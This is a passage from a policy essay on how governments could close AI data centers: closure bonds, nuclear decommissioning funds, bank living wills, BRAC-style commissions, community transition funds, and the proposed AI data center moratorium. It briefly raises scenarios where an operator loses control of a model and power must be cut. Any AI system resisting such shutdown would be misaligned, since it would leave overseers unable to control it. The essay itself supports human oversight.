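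Developers have reason to object to such bonds. A bank that issues a letter of credit charges a fee and may lend the company less for other purposes. With a 2 percent annual fee, a $50 million guarantee would cost $1 million a year, even if nobody ever used it. That would be a minor expense for Meta but a significant one for a small developer still looking for tenants. Developers can also argue that demolition would waste money because another company could reuse the building. A rule could meet this objection by requiring only the removal of hazardous equipment, fuel and batteries unless the building stayed empty.

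Lenders want to be repaid before anyone spends the site's remaining value on clearing it. A closure bond can help them because it provides separate money for that work. Lenders object more strongly to any rule that lets a government end a profitable project early, because the project's future income repays the loan. The same concern makes revocable federal leases hard to finance. The Texas and Virginia laws deal with owners who have finished with a site, and neither helps a government close one that the owner wants to keep.

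### Nuclear funds and bank plans

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required owners of nuclear power plants to show that they will be able to pay for decommissioning. The minimum for a large pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type, starts at $105 million in 1986 dollars and rises with the cost of labor, energy and waste disposal. Most owners have built up the money in a trust fund that they cannot spend on ordinary business, which protects the public if the owner later runs short of cash.

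The minimum covers only removing the radioactive parts of the plant, not storing used fuel or demolishing uncontaminated buildings. Funds invested in the stock market can also lose value. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up apparent shortfalls.

Early closure causes a larger problem because the cleanup fund may still be far too small. When Vermont Yankee shut down in December 2014, its fund held about $665 million, but the owner estimated that decommissioning would cost $1.24 billion in full. Federal rules allow up to 60 years for the work, so the owner planned to let the fund grow for decades before dismantling the plant. In 2019 it sold the plant to a company that promised to finish sooner. A data center fund that built up gradually would have the same weakness, because a safety closure could come when the site was new and the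 fund nearly empty. The Texas wind law's ten-year grace period creates a similar gap.

Large banks have to plan their own closure before they get into trouble. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires them to give regulators resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation both find a plan inadequate, they can order the bank to fix it. If the bank doesn't, they can impose stricter capital requirements or limit its growth, and eventually force it to sell parts of its business.

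The regulators have used these powers. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. When Wells Fargo failed to fix its plan by the end of the year, they restricted its expansion. Reviewing data center plans in this way would be much better than leaving them unexamined until the building is empty.

But having a plan does not ensure that officials will use it. Switzerland has similar requirements, and its regulators had prepared to wind down Credit Suisse. When the bank was about to fail in March 2023, the Swiss government instead arranged for UBS to take it over, with state financial support. Officials feared that carrying out the plan would spread panic through the markets. A government might similarly hesitate to shut down an AI system that banks and hospitals used every day, even if the company had a detailed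 plan for turning it off.

### Who compensates the host community

None of these rules directly addresses political resistance from communities that would lose money from a closure. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, because it lets a cabinet secretary decide without a vote in Congress, but only for models. BRAC limited local representatives' power to block the closure of military bases, and no rule here does the same for buildings.

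Closure bonds don't replace a community's lost income either. A bond could pay to clear Loudoun County's data centers, but the county would still lose the taxes they pay. When the nuclear plant in Zion, Illinois, closed in 1998, the city lost about half of its property tax base. The plant had a decommissioning fund, but it wasn't meant to replace the lost taxes.

California compensated the community around Diablo Canyon, the state's last operating nuclear plant. In 2016 the owner agreed with unions and environmental groups to close it by 2025. A 2018 state law then secured $85 million to help nearby local governments and schools adjust, and $350 million to keep workers at the plant until it closed. This reduced the local cost of closing, but in 2022 the legislature voted to keep the plant open for up to five more years and authorized a loan of up to $1.4 billion, mainly because officials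 feared electricity shortages.

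## Should AI infrastructure have to be closable before it is built?

The case for a closure requirement is that a country may one day need to close some of its AI facilities, for safety or more ordinary reasons, and that closing them becomes harder once they are running. The surrounding county comes to depend on a facility's taxes, and people there will oppose a closure. Exit terms, meaning rules about who can close a site, on what grounds, and at whose expense, are therefore easiest to set before anyone has built the site or spent the revenue.

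### Would safety ever require closing a building?

In most emergencies, a county could keep its data center. Turning off the model should be enough or, if the operator refuses or has lost control, cutting both grid and generator power for a few days.

Closing buildings makes more sense when the problem is the total amount of computing power rather than one model. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the training of new AI systems. Inspectors can't easily tell from outside what a data center is running, so the agreement might require companies to empty some sites. No such agreement exists, but some industry leaders have said they would accept a joint slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data center construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites two of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause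 if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

A long pause can also turn into a closure. If the government let a building stand but stopped its owner from replacing old servers, a county like Loudoun, which taxes computers on their depreciated value, would lose much of that tax revenue within a few years. The county would then have almost as much reason to object as if the building had closed.

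A data center is more likely to close because its owner goes bankrupt, its equipment becomes obsolete, or its region runs short of power than because of dangerous AI. Exit terms could therefore be useful even if AI never causes a disaster.

### Are exit terms cheaper to set early?

Local dependence on data centers grows after construction in some places, such as Loudoun, but not in others. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, tax revenue will probably fall once Meta's campus is finished. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) notes that tax breaks often offset some or all of the revenue that data centers bring. Such tax breaks make a site a worse deal for the public, but they may also make it easier to close, because a county that has given up most of the revenue loses less if the site closes.

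There are fairly strong reasons to set closure terms before construction. At that stage, the company needs a permit and has little money at stake, and the county hasn't yet hired teachers with revenue from the project. Early terms may also reduce the compensation the government owes for a closure. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and courts consider what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested. An owner who accepted a closure clause at the start would probably have a weaker claim if the government later used the clause.

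But a company that has not yet built anything can still go elsewhere. A county that demands exit terms may lose the project to a neighbor that doesn't, so state or federal rules would work better than local ones. Later legislators can also undo the terms, as Virginia's did in 2023 when they offered the largest investors a longer tax exemption. Exit terms are more likely to last if they take effect by default, so that opponents need to win a vote to stop them.

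### Six designs

| Design | Obstacle it reduces | Likely opponents | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing closure commission | Host members' power to block closures in Congress | Data center owners and host-district members | Military bases and veterans' hospitals |
| Subsidies that expire | The need to pass a repeal | Companies, and places still hoping for a site | Virginia's tax exemption |
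| Limit on reliance on data center revenue | The hole a closure leaves in a county's budget | Homeowners, schools and county boards | Loudoun County |
| Prepaid transition fund | Uncompensated losses for workers and towns | Developers, especially small ones | The Diablo Canyon and Zion nuclear plants |
| Revocable lease | The lack of a legal power to close | Lenders and developers | Data centers on military land |
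| Fewer sites | The number of representatives with something to lose | Places left out | Nuclear missiles and the Super Collider |

An AI commission would use BRAC's all-or-nothing vote, but it should be permanent because Congress has refused to authorize another BRAC round. The veterans' hospitals commission failed because senators saw the list of closures before they had confirmed its members. To avoid this, AI commissioners could serve overlapping terms and stay in office until the Senate confirmed their successors.

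Two features of BRAC would transfer poorly to data centers. The Pentagon owned its bases, but private data center owners might be entitled to compensation, and opponents could block closures by refusing to fund the compensation, so Congress would need to set the money aside in advance. The all-or-nothing vote also works best with a long list, because if the list named only one site, its representative could trade favors for the votes to reject it. A commission therefore suits a gradual, planned reduction in computing power better than the closure of one dangerous site, and it would be far too slow for an emergency.

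If a subsidy expires, the legislature has to pass a new law to extend it, whereas Virginia's Senate in 2026 needed a new law to end the exemption early. The expiry date has to be fairly close to make a difference. A five-year exemption would cover roughly one generation of servers, and the legislature could reconsider before the company bought the next. Companies would reasonably object that they can't plan a building around a five-year tax rule, since they expect to use the building for much longer than the servers. Expiry would not close any site, but it would give owners less reason to keep an unprofitable one open.

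A state could also limit how much of a county's regular budget may come from data center taxes, with the rest going into a reserve or toward paying off debt. Suppose Virginia set the limit at 20 percent of local taxes. Loudoun expects about $1.2 billion from data centers out of roughly $2.7 billion in local taxes, so it could spend about $530 million of the data center money each year and would set aside $670 million. After five years, the reserve would hold about $3.3 billion, enough to replace the county's data center revenue for almost three years.

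However, Loudoun would have to raise its other taxes by about 45 percent to keep its services at their current level. If the county had adopted the limit before its first data center opened, it would have no such gap to fill. The drawback for new hosts is that residents who get no immediate tax cut or new school have less reason to accept a data center.

A transition fund, unlike a closure bond, would pay the people who lose income from a closure. For example, a company could guarantee to replace all of a county's lost taxes in the first year after a closure, then 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent in the next four. For a site that pays $50 million a year in taxes, the guarantee would total $150 million. A bank guarantee for that amount would cost $3 million a year at a 2 percent fee. Support for workers would probably add little, since most data centers have few permanent staff. The guarantee should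 cover the full amount from opening day, to avoid a shortfall like Vermont Yankee's.

Payments that last only while a site operates give recipients a reason to defend it, while payments triggered by closure make the closure easier to accept. But compensation may not be enough, as the delay in closing the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant suggests. A transition fund could satisfy the town that hosts a data center, but it would not help hospitals and banks elsewhere that relied on the center.

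On public land, the government can write exit terms into the lease. Congress could stop secretaries from waiving the right to revoke leases for large AI sites on military land. It could also require a schedule of termination payments that fall as the equipment ages, so lenders would know in advance how much they could recover. Because a revocable lease would let one official close a site alone, the lease should state the permitted grounds for revocation.

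Building in fewer places seems the least practical of the six. The Super Collider's single host could not save it, but the missile bases have survived with only a few hosts, probably because those hosts depend on them heavily. A data center near a large city with a mixed economy should therefore be easier to close than one in a poor rural parish. But developers are moving to rural areas because they need land and power, and a federal rule on location would override decisions that states and localities now make.

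The revenue limit and the transition fund look the most useful. States could adopt both without Congress, and both give a community less reason to resist a shutdown instead of overriding its resistance.

### Objections

Exit terms would raise financing costs. Suppose lenders see a 1 percent chance each year that the government will close a site, and they would lose half of a $10 billion loan if it did. They would want about $50 million a year in extra interest. If the government promised to repay the loan after a closure, most of that extra interest would disappear, but taxpayers would take on the same expected cost.

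Lenders already face some of this risk, because a legislature can pass a closure law at any time and they have to guess how much compensation it would provide. Clear terms would reduce the guesswork. But terms that make a closure easier also make it more likely, so they would still add some cost and stop some projects. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how likely the country is to need a closure.

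Another objection is that local resistance is legitimate representation. A member of Congress who opposes a closure to protect a county's schools is doing her job, and she may stop one that is rash or vindictive. A president could use closures to punish an AI company he disliked, as some suspected Johnson and Nixon of closing military bases to punish opponents. But local dependence protects a site whether the reasons for closing it are good or bad, and it does little for a company whose host community doesn't need it. Companies would be protected more evenly if the government had to publish its reasons, give the community a hearing and submit to prompt court review. Communities could still argue against a closure but could not block it alone.

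Dispersing sites can also make AI services more resilient, since a storm or an attack in one place is less likely to interrupt them. But resilience requires spare capacity in several regions with separate power supplies, not a data center in most congressional districts. Companies don't seem to have spread out for this reason, since most data centers are close to others. Resilience also makes a service harder to shut down, because a service that keeps running when one site fails will also keep running when a government closes one. Backup sites would therefore need the same shutdown arrangements as the main site.

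Closing a data center also achieves little if its work moves abroad. Chinese Bitcoin miners shipped their machines overseas, and an AI company could copy a model to another country much faster. This is a strong objection to one country closing sites alone, but a weaker one if the main AI powers act together. A company that moved would also still need another building with an enormous power supply. Exit terms could also help countries reach an agreement, because a government cannot credibly promise another government that it will close its data centers if it lacks the power to do so.

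If better algorithms soon let a model that now needs a huge campus run on a small one, closing the campus would do less for safety. But the same progress could leave data centers without tenants. The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a large gain in efficiency among the events that could reduce demand for chips and energy. It also warns that data centers are often so specialized that replacing a tenant may be difficult or infeasible. If tenants left, ordinary closures would become more common and exit terms more useful. Demand could instead grow as AI gets cheaper, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted in 2025.

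Public hostility to data centers is perhaps more useful for negotiating exit terms than for closing working sites, because a developer that fears losing a vote has a reason to accept such terms. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) cites figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, showing that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed the entire town council in 2024 after it approved an Amazon data center, Tran reports. But the Data Center Watch figures cover planned construction and combine cancellations with delays, so they are weak evidence of whether this hostility would make a working site easy to close.

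### Are AI companies becoming too big to fail?

The country may also come to depend on AI companies, and rules for individual counties would not prevent this. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AI firms are "positioned to be too big to fail", meaning the government would have to rescue them because their collapse would do so much damage. It also warns that public investment in AI infrastructure would commit taxpayers to the industry for years. If so, a government might refuse to close data centers even if no member of Congress worried about local jobs.

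The industry's borrowing supports part of this claim. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Yicai's summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report. Such borrowing made up about 31 percent of bonds from investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6 percent. According to Now Finance's account of the same report, the debts, guarantees and future leases behind this infrastructure may exceed $3 trillion.

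A January 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), suggests that companies will need still more outside money. It says they are expected to spend nearly $3 trillion on data centers but to provide only $1.4 trillion of that themselves by 2028.

Officials and investors are worried too. Tran reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, acknowledged that a slowdown in AI investment could cause a recession. AI investment accounted for about 40 percent of US economic growth in 2025. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reports that 87 percent of finance professionals in the Fed's autumn survey named AI as a salient risk, up from half in the spring. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents were also thinking of AI-driven cyberattacks.

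The main evidence against the claim is that banks have lent AI companies relatively little. The Chicago Fed estimated that loans to AI-related industries averaged about 0.8 percent of large banks' assets. Business loans to these industries, including money promised but not yet lent, equaled about 25 percent of the banks' core capital, which absorbs losses. The Chicago Fed thought it highly unlikely that the banks would lose that much, although it could not measure loans that reach AI companies through other lenders. In November the Federal Reserve also found the banking system resilient overall.

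A company can also fail without its data centers closing, because a bankruptcy court can sell them to a new owner. And a government that would rescue the whole industry could still close a few sites. The too-big-to-fail claim is therefore more convincing for the whole industry than for one company or building. It matters most for a broad limit on computing power, which could hurt many borrowers at once.

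Some groups want politicians to promise now that they won't bail out the AI industry. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry "under any circumstance", and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a bailout. The Swiss rescue of Credit Suisse suggests that such promises are hard to keep in a crisis.

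### Stopping growth first

Halting data center construction would also stop dependence from growing. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced their moratorium bill in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

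The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has either very high power per server rack or liquid cooling. The ban would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met several conditions:

- The federal government reviews AI products for safety before their release.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI.
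- New or upgraded data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment.
- They receive no government subsidies, create union jobs and need the approval of affected communities.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

Supporters have different reasons for wanting a moratorium. Sanders presented it as a way "to ensure the safety of humanity" and said Congress was far behind in understanding AI, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Ocasio-Cortez cited surveillance, sexually explicit deepfakes and rising electricity bills. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control over AI. This argument, like the case for early exit terms, assumes that the public has the most bargaining power before construction.

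In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Its prospects have improved because Democrats have since won both chambers. On November 17, several House Democrats called for its passage, including Jim McGovern, the party's top member on the Rules Committee (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the committee that handles energy, also supports a national moratorium, according to a Food & Water Watch campaign letter (*Congress*). But President Trump wants more data centers and could veto the bill, and Democrats are divided over it.

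Local interests don't clearly explain who supports the bill. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who opposes it, represents Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. But one cosponsor, Steve Cohen, represents Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI built one of the country's largest AI sites.

Some people who take AI's dangers seriously oppose the moratorium. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that if the United States paused alone, computing power, money and talent would eventually concentrate in countries where American voters have no influence. He thinks a pause could work only with an enforceable international treaty, but that politicians would pass the popular domestic ban and postpone the treaty. He also fears a political backlash, because moderates could attack the moratorium to prove they were not against technology. Warner and fellow Democratic senator John Fetterman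 denounced the bill within hours.

The export ban partly addresses Leicht's worry about work moving abroad, but he points out that supply chains would shift over time and that other countries already have computing power. Instead of a pause, he would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then add independent audits, and later narrow rules for the problems the audits find. His plan includes no way to close data centers if the audits find a serious problem.

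Koopman and Frazier, who oppose regulation, argue in *The problem with pausing data centers* that pausing data centers means pausing AI and gives whoever controls permits the power to ration progress. They note that a 2023 open letter demanded a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, but no pause followed and the predicted catastrophe never came. In their view, developers make AI safer by releasing it and fixing the problems that appear.

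Three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about much more capable systems, and Koopman and Frazier wrote before the breach that led to the AI Kill Switch Act. Their argument about permits is stronger. It also applies to exit terms, because an official who can close a data center can use that threat to win other concessions from its owner.

A moratorium would not close any data center that is already running, and it could make existing ones more valuable. The Chicago Fed reports that only 1.6 percent of US data center space was vacant in the first half of 2025. If companies could not build more, owners could charge higher rents and would have more reason to resist a closure. This may be one way a moratorium could worsen the concentration of wealth, as Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* predicts. The ban on upgrades would tend to lower the value of existing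 data centers if it stopped owners from replacing old servers, but the bill does not define "upgrading".

Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring exit terms for new data centers in the law that ends the moratorium. The bill's conditions for ending the moratorium include community approval of new construction but don't cover how to close a site later.
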